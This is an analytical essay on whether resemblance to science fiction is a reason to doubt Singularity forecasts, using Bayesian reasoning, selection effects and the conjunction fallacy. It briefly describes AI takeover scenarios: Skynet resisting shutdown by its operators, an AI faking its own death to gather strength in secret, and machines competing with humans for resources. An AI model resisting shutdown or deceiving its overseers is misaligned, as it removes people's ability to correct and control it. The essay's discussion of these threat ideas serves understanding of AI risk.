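# Why people dismiss Singularity predictions as science fiction, and whether they are right to

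## The forecast and the objection

The technological Singularity is the forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence, improve themselves, and change the world beyond what people can now predict. The statistician I. J. Good published its central argument in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the name in 1993 and gave the forecast a date. Many people respond that it sounds like science fiction, and some consider it no further. The science-fiction objection is the argument that this resemblance is a reason to reject or ignore the forecast.

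### The forecast in steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's version into three events. People build computers of at least human intelligence, say within 100 years. Those computers raise their own intelligence, quickly and repeatedly, until they are far more intelligent than people. The result is a transformation so large that the world becomes unrecognisable. Each event can happen only if the one before it happens, so the probability of the whole is a product:

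P(transformation) = P(human-level machines) × P(self-improvement, given such machines) × P(transformation, given self-improvement)

Anyone who thinks the forecast very unlikely must therefore assign a very low probability to at least one step in the argument, or fairly low probabilities to all of them. Someone can accept human-level machines but doubt runaway self-improvement.

Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, and came to the idea through early work on machine learning. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an early version. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, engineers could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to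 design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage he expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, but doubted it.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous is only a few lines long, and the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reproduces it:

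1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

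The definition guarantees only one turn of the loop, since a machine better than people at everything is better at designing machines. For an explosion, each generation of machines has to find the next improvement at least about as easy as its predecessor found the last one, and Good asserted this more than he argued for it. His argument also doesn't address whether the outcome is good for anybody. Barrat found a short autobiography from 1998 in which Good wrote that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction".

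Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, he presented the essay that people usually cite, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, a computer interface so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Good had put his main hope in machines, and in 1962 suggested "specially bred men and women" only as a fallback in case machine intelligence had a limit.

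Vinge expected sudden change because of an analogy about speed. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such experiments much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. He therefore called the change the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", so forecasters cannot say much about what comes after it.

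Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He also described how the prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). Improvement in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, and the event would never come. So the essay makes a conditional argument and gives readers a way to tell if it is going wrong. It also cites science-fiction stories, including one by Greg Bear as a picture of the change happening within hours.

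That mixture matches Vinge's two careers. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000 and won Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction, for his novels. Popular Science headlined his obituary *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* and mentioned his professorship only in the text.

### Four claims in one phrase

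Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the company whose chips train most large AI systems. *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) features his remark about putting numbers on the danger from AI, in which he said that many people grew up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful". It is unclear from this whether Huang thinks the danger is unreal, badly described, or merely a bad subject for public discussion. The phrase "that's science fiction" is ambiguous in the same way. People can use it to make at least four different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

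One is about origin, that the idea came out of fiction. Popular Science's 2014 article *The End Is A.I.* says, "It's a theory that was proposed by a SF writer." This is about half right. Vinge was such a writer, but Good's papers came two decades before the *Omni* piece, and Barrat traces them to Good's study of artificial neural networks, including an evaluation of one early network, the Perceptron, that IBM asked him to make in 1960. Vinge himself credited the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, while doubting that von Neumann had superhuman machines in mind. Good, however, admitted that fiction had already raised the idea. The longer quotation of the 1965 passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* includes his remark that people seldom made the point "outside of science fiction", followed by "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In any case,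 the idea's origin bears on whether the forecast will come true only if ideas from fiction tend to fail.

A second claim supplies something like that premise: the forecast is improbable because it resembles fiction, wherever it came from. Nielsen states this claim clearly, though he opposes it. He thinks people scorn the Singularity mainly because "it seems at first glance like an outlandish, science-fictional proposition", and he calls that reason superficial. Of the four claims, this one bears most directly on probability, and it most needs a figure for how often forecasts that sound like fiction come true, compared with other forecasts.

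The complaint may instead be that the details resemble a film plot, and someone can press that complaint hard while still expecting the Singularity. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a 2021 survey by Roman Yampolskiy that is hostile to the sceptics, includes "Terminator-like fantasies" among the phrases they use. (In *The Terminator*, from 1984, a military computer system sets out to exterminate humanity.) Fookeer's 2026 student essay, *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?*, makes the complaint more carefully. It says the classical scenario "bears the hallmarks of science fiction", namely a dramatic rupture, a single pivotal agent and a timeline that nobody can verify. Fookeer rejects these details but keeps Good's argument. People who take the forecast very seriously make the same complaint. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,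 wrote that notions of a "robot rebellion" driven by resentment are "the stuff of science fiction". It considered it more plausible that machines would endanger humans by competing for resources they need to survive.

The last claim is that nobody need take the believers seriously. The science journalist John Horgan, in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reprints, called the Singularity a religious vision, attributed it to a yearning for transcendence, and told engineers to work on real problems instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the singularity". He borrowed the best-known jibe on the subject, "the rapture for nerds", from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. A milder version of the claim appears in the conclusions of a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Yampolskiy quotes. The panel was sceptical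 of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It had reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and also doubted the idea itself, but its wording still classifies the views by who holds them.

Judging a claim by its source is sometimes reasonable, because a person who cannot check an argument has to rely on the record and motives of whoever makes it. This is much less useful for an argument short enough to read, such as Good's, which takes about a minute.

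In practice, people switch between these claims. Within a few sentences, the *Popular Science* article goes from who proposed the theory to its imagery to the "myths" its believers must accept. Yampolskiy's survey lists "AI risk is science fiction", without an argument, among objections left for later work. Both he and Huang are discussing danger from AI, which is a further claim beyond the Singularity forecast, so an objection to the idea of killer robots may not apply to the forecast.

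### Bayes' rule and its vocabulary

Checking the claim about improbability takes a little probability theory. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 1 in 5. The prior is the probability that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

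Suppose someone receives a text message about an undelivered parcel and wonders whether it is a fraud. Of the last 100 such messages on their phone, 20 were fraudulent. Those 100 messages are the reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one with. The base rate of fraud in that class is 20 percent, so the prior odds of fraud are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

The recipient spots a spelling mistake. Suppose 60 percent of fraudulent messages contain one, and 5 percent of genuine messages do. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the posterior odds are 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, and the probability of fraud rises from 20 percent to 75 percent. Counting messages gives the same answer. 12 of the 20 frauds and 4 of the 80 genuine messages have a mistake, so 12 of the 16 misspelt messages are frauds.

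The reference class matters as much as the evidence. Suppose the recipient is waiting for a parcel, and only 5 in 100 of the messages that arrive at such times are fraudulent. The prior odds fall to 1 to 19. The spelling mistake, with the same ratio of 12, now gives odds of 12 to 19, a probability of about 39 percent. Two careful people who choose different reference classes could therefore agree on everything about the mistake and still disagree about whether the message is probably a fraud.

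A feature doesn't change the odds of fraud if it is equally common in fraudulent and genuine messages. For example, if nine in ten of each name a real courier company, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the name isn't evidence either way, however striking it may look.

Barrat writes that Good, a committed Bayesian and an atheist, raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1 late in life. Evidence can also fail to change a belief when the starting probability is zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. No evidence can therefore persuade someone who gives the Singularity no chance because of how it sounds.

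In this calculation, a doubter can use the resemblance to science fiction either to set the prior or to update it, but doing both counts the same fact twice. To set the prior, the doubter uses forecasts that sound like science fiction as the reference class and takes a low prior from their base rate. To update it, the doubter starts from another class, such as forecasts about computing, and treats the resemblance as evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1. Either method is legitimate if the data support the base rate or likelihood ratio it uses.

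### Two questions

Whether the objection is sound depends on base rates, likelihood ratios, and the attention it takes to examine a forecast. People cannot examine every strange forecast they hear, so they may reasonably skip some.

It would take experiments and surveys to show whether films and novels lead people to make the objection. Yampolskiy thinks it likely that many AI researchers suffer from "Terminator-aversion" because the press sensationalises the subject, so any mention of AI risk makes them think of Hollywood. He gives no measurements. Huang's remark hints at the opposite effect, that fiction makes people more worried about AI. Fiction could affect different people in each of these ways.

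Why people dismiss Singularity predictions and whether they are right to are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. If the parcel's recipient had learned from a television comedy to distrust misspelt messages, the rule would still have a likelihood ratio of 12 and would still work. Somebody who has never seen a film about robots can still reason badly, for example by rejecting the Singularity after comparing it with a badly chosen set of past predictions.

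Why people dismiss the Singularity matters when others treat their doubts as evidence against it. If most listeners dismiss it because of films, and would have done so just as readily had it been on its way, then their dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a bystander should not count it for or against the forecast.

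## Does resembling fiction make a forecast less probable?

Resemblance to science fiction lowers a forecast's probability only if false forecasts appear in fiction more often than true ones do. If fiction had anticipated 30 percent of the forecasts that came true and 60 percent of those that failed, the likelihood ratio would be 30/60, or 0.5. A forecast that started at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) would then fall to about 11 percent (odds of 1 to 8). If the two figures were swapped, the same forecast would rise to about 33 percent.

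Most things in science fiction surely never happen, as doubters often point out, but that alone doesn't give the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are true, and that half of the true ideas and half of the false ones appear in fiction. Fiction then contains 50 true ideas and 450 false ones, so 90% of its ideas are false, but so are 90% of the 500 ideas that don't appear in fiction. The likelihood ratio in this example is 1, so resembling fiction doesn't make an idea any more or less probable.

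### Neither prophets nor "anti-prophets"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares in effect argue that the ratio is close to 1. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online companion to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, they write that novelists have no special power to foresee the future, but that nobody should treat them as "anti-prophets" either, as if every idea in a story had to fail. Novelists described aircraft and trips to the Moon before either existed, and H. G. Wells described a kind of atomic bomb in 1914. Yudkowsky and Soares think fiction misleads both people who assume it is true and people who assume it is false. In the vast majority of cases, they would rather ignore it and judge each technology on its own terms.

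Being wrong every time is as hard as being right every time, because it takes the same sensitivity to the facts. The philosopher Adam Piovarchy, in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, distinguishes unreliable people from anti-reliable ones. Someone who calls coin tosses correctly half the time is unreliable, and their calls carry no information. Someone who gets every toss wrong is anti-reliable, and a gambler could get rich by betting against them.

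Piovarchy thinks people overlook this because an ignorant person gets almost every open question wrong. An open question such as what the world will be like in 2100 has one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones. A novelist who gets it wrong has shown only ordinary ignorance, and ruling out the novelist's answer hardly helps anyone find the right one.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, applied the likelihood test to flying saucers. Plenty of embarrassing people believe in them, which is evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress the saucer cults, so that a world with aliens would have fewer of them. Similarly, films about machines overtaking people are evidence against that happening only if there would be fewer such films in a world where it was going to happen, and it is hard to see why there would be.

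Resembling fiction may even make a forecast slightly more probable. The blogger skluug argues that rogue-AI stories and the real concern about AI rest on the same two premises: people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and those machines may not share human goals. If writers use the theme because these premises are plausible, the existence of the stories is very weak evidence for the concern. It is very weak because a screenwriter only needs a premise that an audience will accept for the length of a film.

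So fiction is not a reliable guide to what won't happen. But the "anti-prophets" reply is incomplete, because a doubter doesn't need novelists to be wrong every time. A ratio of 0.5 would halve the odds and still allow many successful predictions. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to suspect a ratio below 1 in an earlier essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Even the most diligent science-fiction writers are storytellers first. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors, but less fun to watch. If writers prefer dramatic events, and dramatic events are rarer than dull ones, false forecasts will be over-represented in fiction.

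*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* offers a test based on the same suspicion. Under this test, a prediction warrants a little more scepticism if it could be the plot of a successful book or film, would make people say they were living in interesting times if it came true, and is about events within the next three or four decades. Vinge's version of the Singularity meets all three criteria.

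A pandemic would also have got three yeses in 2011, when the film *Contagion* came out, and one arrived nine years later. The essay uses that film as its main example of the bias. The film's virus killed 25 to 30 percent of the people it infected, in every age group, and could kill within 48 hours. The essay puts the fatality rate of Covid-19 at no more than 1 percent for people under 70, and death usually took at least two weeks. The film was right about the event but more dramatic than reality in nearly every detail. One film can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that the pull towards drama affects details more than the general idea.

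### The selection effect

Christopher King's argument is the strongest on the other side, and it works even if novelists predict the future as well as anyone else. It concerns the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, but applies equally to the Singularity. King grants that science-fiction stories have often anticipated later progress. But people tend to hear of an idea only if it is well supported or entertaining, so among the ideas they hear of, the ones from fiction will be worse than average.

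Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox. MacIver (2020) illustrates it with professional tennis players. Short, slow people rarely become professionals, so a short professional is probably fast. Height and speed are negatively correlated among professionals, even if they are uncorrelated or slightly positively correlated in the general population. Brilliant's *Berkson's Paradox* gives an example closer to fiction, in which researchers found that readers' ratings of books fell after the books won literary awards. A prize gives people a reason to read a book other than expecting to like it, so more of them are disappointed. A film can do much the same for an idea by bringing it to people who would never have come across it on its merits.

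The 1,000 invented ideas can show how large the effect might be. Suppose a person hears about every true idea, because its support gets it noticed, and every idea in fiction, but no others.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of, in fiction | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Heard of, not in fiction | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| All ideas heard of | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Never heard of | 0 | 450 | 0% |

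This person hears of 550 ideas, and 100 of them (18 percent) are true. Fiction is the source of 500 of the ideas, and 50 of those (10 percent) are true. Somebody who hears of an idea and then learns that it appears in fiction should lower the probability they give it from 18 percent to 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, because half of the true ideas they hear of and all of the false ones are in fiction. In this sense King is right, and "it sounds like science fiction" is a reason for doubt.

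But the discount should not take the probability below 10 percent, which is the base rate, the share of true ideas among the whole thousand. Hearing of the idea had counted as evidence for it, because true ideas were more likely to reach the person. Once the person knows they would have heard the idea from fiction anyway, they lose that evidence and nothing else. Someone who starts from the base rate and then subtracts for fiction gets odds of 1 to 18, or about 5 percent. That is a mistake, because they are taking away credit they never gave the idea.

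*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* shows the same limit with a different example. In it, two respected Mormon archaeologists publish papers on the same day. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. Both claims sound equally odd, but the Zulu claim deserves more attention, because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the other one whether or not it is true. If it then turned out that many Mormons read their scripture as teaching the Zulu claim too, that claim would fall back to the probability it had before anyone published, but no lower.

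### Changing the assumptions

The illustration is crude, since it assumes that any idea a person encounters outside fiction is certain to be true. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | True, of all ideas heard of | True, of those in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18% | 10% |
| One in five false ideas outside fiction also gets through | 16% | 10% |
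| Every idea gets through | 10% | 10% |
| Outside fiction, one in ten true ideas and three in ten false ideas get through | 9% | 10% |
| Only half of the false ideas in fiction get through | 31% | 18% |
| Fiction contains 60% of true ideas and 30% of false ones | 27% | 18% |
| Fiction contains 30% of true ideas and 60% of false ones | 16% | 5% |

An idea's appearance in fiction is a reason to think it less probable only if, outside fiction, true ideas reach people more easily than false ones. If every idea reaches people, appearing in fiction makes no difference to how probable it is. If rumours and scares outside fiction spread more easily than sober findings, an appearance in fiction is slight evidence that the idea is true.

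A fictional idea also returns to exactly the base rate only because of the original figures. If people filter out half of fiction's false ideas, a fictional idea stays well above the base rate even after the discount. It can fall below the base rate only if fiction contains false ideas more often than true ones, as in the last row, and the extra drop then comes from novelists' poor record, not from the selection effect. In the row above that, fiction is a good predictor, but King's point still holds because a fictional idea is less likely to be true than the average idea that reaches people.

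How much this discount applies to the Singularity depends on how a person heard of it. Someone who knows the idea only from films would probably never have met it otherwise, and should not treat having heard of it as evidence that it is true. A computer scientist who came across it in Good's papers would have heard of it without the films, so the discount hardly applies. But if the researchers who promote the idea took it up because they found it exciting, their support is weaker evidence, just as the Mormon archaeologist's was.

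### When somebody examines the evidence

In King's argument, having heard of an idea matters only as a sign that support for it exists somewhere. Someone who can examine that support directly has little need to use the sign or correct it.

With the invented figures, the discount changes the probability less as the person's judgement improves. Suppose they examine every idea they have heard of and correctly judge nine in ten of the true ones and nine in ten of the false ones. They approve 45 true ideas and 45 false ones from fiction, so an approved idea from fiction is 50 percent likely to be true. Among all the ideas they have heard of, they approve 90 true ones and 45 false ones, so an approved idea is 67 percent likely to be true. If they judge 99 in 100 correctly, these probabilities rise to 92 percent and 96 percent. The discount halves the odds in both cases, but halving very high odds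 barely changes the probability, and if their judgement were perfect, the discount would have no effect.

So examination removes the discount only to the extent that the examiner is good at it. For a forecast about machines that nobody has yet built, even experts may be right closer to nine times in ten than 99 times in 100, or even less often, so a careful doubter can keep some of the discount after reading the arguments. But they can't reasonably stay at their first impression of 10 percent after an examination that should have moved them to 50. King doesn't treat the argument as decisive either. Even after adding others, including one from long trends in human prosperity, King finds the case for taking the danger seriously at least as strong as the case for calling it ridiculous.

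### Plots and forecasts

A film tells one particular story, and a particular story is improbable because all its details have to come true. Two things can't be more probable together than either is alone (the conjunction rule), so adding a detail can never raise a story's probability. Suppose a plot has five details: a military computer surpasses human intelligence, it does so overnight, it decides to kill everyone, it starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight back. If each detail has a generous 70 percent chance and they are independent, the probability of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Real details are rarely independent, and depending on how they are linked, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 70 percent.

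This is a good argument against expecting the film's plot to come true, but not against the general forecast that machines will surpass people, because the plot is only one way that could happen. The forecast must be at least as probable as the plot, so its probability is at least 17 percent. If someone then shows that the plot is absurd and has a probability near zero, that minimum falls to near zero, but the forecast's probability doesn't change.

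For the same reason, skluug doesn't think the time travel in *The Terminator* matters much. People who ask whether the danger from AI is like that film aren't asking about assassins from the future. Some critics also complain that the film's machines hate humanity, but skluug points out that this isn't in the plot. Skynet, the computer in the story, attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to shut it down.

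Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence describes the problem in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. He calls the question of whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition", which makes it roughly one possibility among 10³⁰. About 98 bits of evidence would be needed just to make it worth considering, and a handful more would make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find the right possibility, and anyone who begins with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. Even a careful novelist can't avoid the problem, because a story can't give its hero a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent.

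The rule applies to believers too. The Singularity is a chain of three steps, and if each has a 70 percent chance given the one before, the whole chain has a 34 percent chance. Every date or mechanism that a forecaster adds lowers the probability further. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the grounds that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. By the standard Yudkowsky set for *The Matrix*, the Sable story can illustrate their argument but can't make its conclusion more probable.

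### Why details persuade

Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, even though, by the conjunction rule, it can't make the story more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together.

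Students did the same with disasters. On average, they put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, and the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are together. An invasion would make a break in relations quite likely, and that impression influences people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

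Another of their experiments supports the idea that a causal link between details makes the combination seem more probable. They asked students which was more probable: that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 58 percent chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, the share fell to 29 percent.

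The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme, but not with his wish to discredit the original findings. Another objection is that people who see both options may read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the two statements. Gigerenzer's remedy is also hard to apply to the Singularity, which would happen at most once, so there is no set of cases to count.

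These results complicate the science-fiction objection. They suggest that a vivid plot makes people overrate a forecast, so a listener who finds the film version gripping should lower their estimate of that version's probability. But the bare forecast may then seem less likely than the film version, although it can't be, because the film version includes everything in the forecast.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a second error, which makes the bare forecast seem less likely than it is. People who judge by imagining scenarios favour outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, and underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and each could take many forms. Suppose there were ten independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of success. A sceptic could fairly call each one far-fetched, yet the chance that at least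 one succeeds would be about 40 percent. Real routes would share obstacles, which would lower that figure, but finding each scenario unlikely would still not be enough reason to reject the forecast.

### "Hollywood invented it"

The argument from origin doesn't rely on probabilities. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, a collection of quick reasons for doubting that AI threatens human existence, states it briefly: "AI researchers didn't come up with this concern, Hollywood did." The argument adds that fiction starts from entertaining premises, not from what technology can realistically do. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by a group of AI researchers, hints at the argument more gently, opening by calling the threat from superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

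The claim about Hollywood is historically wrong. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of early arguments that AI could be catastrophic, and several of the main ones come from mathematicians. In lectures in 1949, John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, he thought the process could become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good had described his intelligence explosion by 1959, 25 years before *The Terminator*.

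The claim is much stronger if "Hollywood" is replaced with "fiction". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill all but one human. That play and John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) both came before Turing and von Neumann wrote on the subject. But the earliest entry on the timeline is an essay. Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) predicted that machines would one day hold "real supremacy" over the world and called for their destruction.

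After that, ideas passed between fiction and non-fiction in both directions. In 1966, Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* and a non-fiction work by an author named Cade both described rival powers racing to build superintelligent computers, one of which ends up in control. Muehlhauser traces the idea of an AI that fakes its own death and gathers strength in secret to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*. He concludes that the ideas grew and changed gradually as they passed from person to person. Novelists can fairly take credit for the idea of a robot revolt, but in the timeline, the reasoning behind an intelligence explosion comes mainly from von Neumann and Good.

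Even a purely fictional origin would not show that the forecast is false. If writers choose premises for entertainment, their choice is no evidence for or against those premises, so an idea with no other support is as probable as its base rate. Any argument found for it later still counts in full. A scientific origin doesn't guarantee that a forecast is right either. I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and it did not.

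A more careful version of the argument concerns the believer rather than the idea. In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Blanchard argues that people can have reason to worry about whether a belief is true, or how they came to hold it, when a source with known faults agrees with them. In *When Is Company Unwelcome?* (2020), Levy concludes that the worry is warranted when the belief seems to express the source's fault. The relevant fault in film studios is a taste for spectacle. The idea of a sudden war between people and robots does seem to express that taste, but the claim that a good enough machine could design a better one does not obviously do so.

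Piovarchy replies that such agreement is rarely a reason to change one's mind, unless it shows that a faulty way of forming beliefs is more common among people like oneself than one had thought. A doubter could try to show this about believers in the Singularity, perhaps by finding that most of them met the idea in novels and never checked it. Vinge would be an obvious candidate, since he wrote both the novels and the essay. But this finding would only reduce the weight of the believers' opinions, and the doubter would still have to find a fault in the arguments of Good and von Neumann.

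## How low should the prior be?

Some people who dismiss the Singularity as science fiction mean that the claim is extraordinary, and they would dismiss it just as quickly if no novelist had ever written about it. A forecast can resemble fiction without being extraordinary. Deadly pandemics are the subject of films, for example, but forecasting one is not extraordinary. A forecast can also be extraordinary without resembling fiction. In 1960, a famous model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, which is about as extraordinary as a forecast can be but doesn't sound like any film.

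The usual slogan is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior, which needs strong evidence before anyone should find it credible. The slogan then follows from Bayes' rule, and almost nobody could object to it. But that definition doesn't settle how low the prior should be. One in ten and one in a million are both low, but a claim with a prior of one in a million needs far more evidence.

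### Nielsen's ranges

In 2011, Nielsen tried to work out how low a probability a reasonable person could assign to the Singularity. He gave each of Vinge's three steps a range of defensible probabilities, and a narrower range for people with moderate views, then multiplied the probabilities across the steps.

| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
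| Rapid self-improvement, given such machines | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| A transformed world, given self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen sets these limits because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He thinks that anyone who puts the chance of human-level machines at 1 percent is claiming to know something deep about how thought works and why computers can't match it, which nobody knew. He considers 99 percent just as overconfident, since there may be an unknown obstacle, or civilization may suffer a major setback within the century. Someone would reach even the lowest figure, 1 in 500, only by being as pessimistic as he allows about all three steps.

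Readers of Nielsen's blog found two weak points. One reader proposed an extra step between the second and third, that the machines will care about the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the step they replace. The algebra is correct, but the reader's point was about the ranges, and the bottom of the final range depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. If each half gets a range of 0.2 to 0.9, as any single step might, the two together get 0.04 to 0.81, and the bottom of the final range falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500.

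Another reader asked what would stop this method from giving a respectable probability to any wild claim that nobody can check. Nielsen answered with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot that orbits Saturn. The probability that a teapot is there is tiny, because engineers control spacecraft weight so tightly that they would notice one on board. So people can justify a very low probability if they know something relevant.

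But people can sometimes justify a very low probability without knowing how the thing works. Someone who knows only that a million lottery tickets were sold can give one ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning without being overconfident. Ignorance about how a thing works leads to a middling probability only if the base rate isn't known to be low. Nielsen's floor therefore holds only if he is right to assume that no relevant base rate is much lower.

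### Aaronson's centuries

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a more pessimistic view three years before Nielsen. *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted the Singularity for about 2045. Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. One of them, that other clever people were already working on it, has no bearing on whether the Singularity will happen.

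His main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far away the solution is. They learn to look for easier questions they would have to answer first, and human-level AI had plenty of those. He also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He had worked on AI himself, including on a team of football-playing robots, and found that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go.

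The remaining reason was the Doomsday Argument. If civilizations typically grow exponentially and then destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live shortly before the end. Aaronson used this argument only as a check on the optimistic assumption that humanity is at the start of a long and glorious history.

If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia". He wasn't convinced that the Singularity was near even if "near" meant before 2300. He also doubted that future minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though it may run faster or slower. If minds work the same way, people could still follow what came after the Singularity, in extreme slow motion.

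Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few human goals that had taken centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Both are good objections to being confident that AI is far off, but they aren't evidence that it is near.

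Aaronson's guess is also closer to Nielsen's range than it looks. Nielsen's lowest probability for this step was 10 percent. If the chance of success is the same every year, an even chance of success within 500 years implies a chance of about 13 percent within the first 100. An even chance within 2,000 years implies about 3 percent. AI progress up to late 2026 has made a guess of centuries hard to defend, but even in 2008 such a guess didn't justify a probability near zero.

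### Which past cases count?

Many doubters start from the record of failed predictions. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and extended the pattern to thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his prediction that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The population model reached infinity in 2026. Both dates have arrived, and neither prediction came true.

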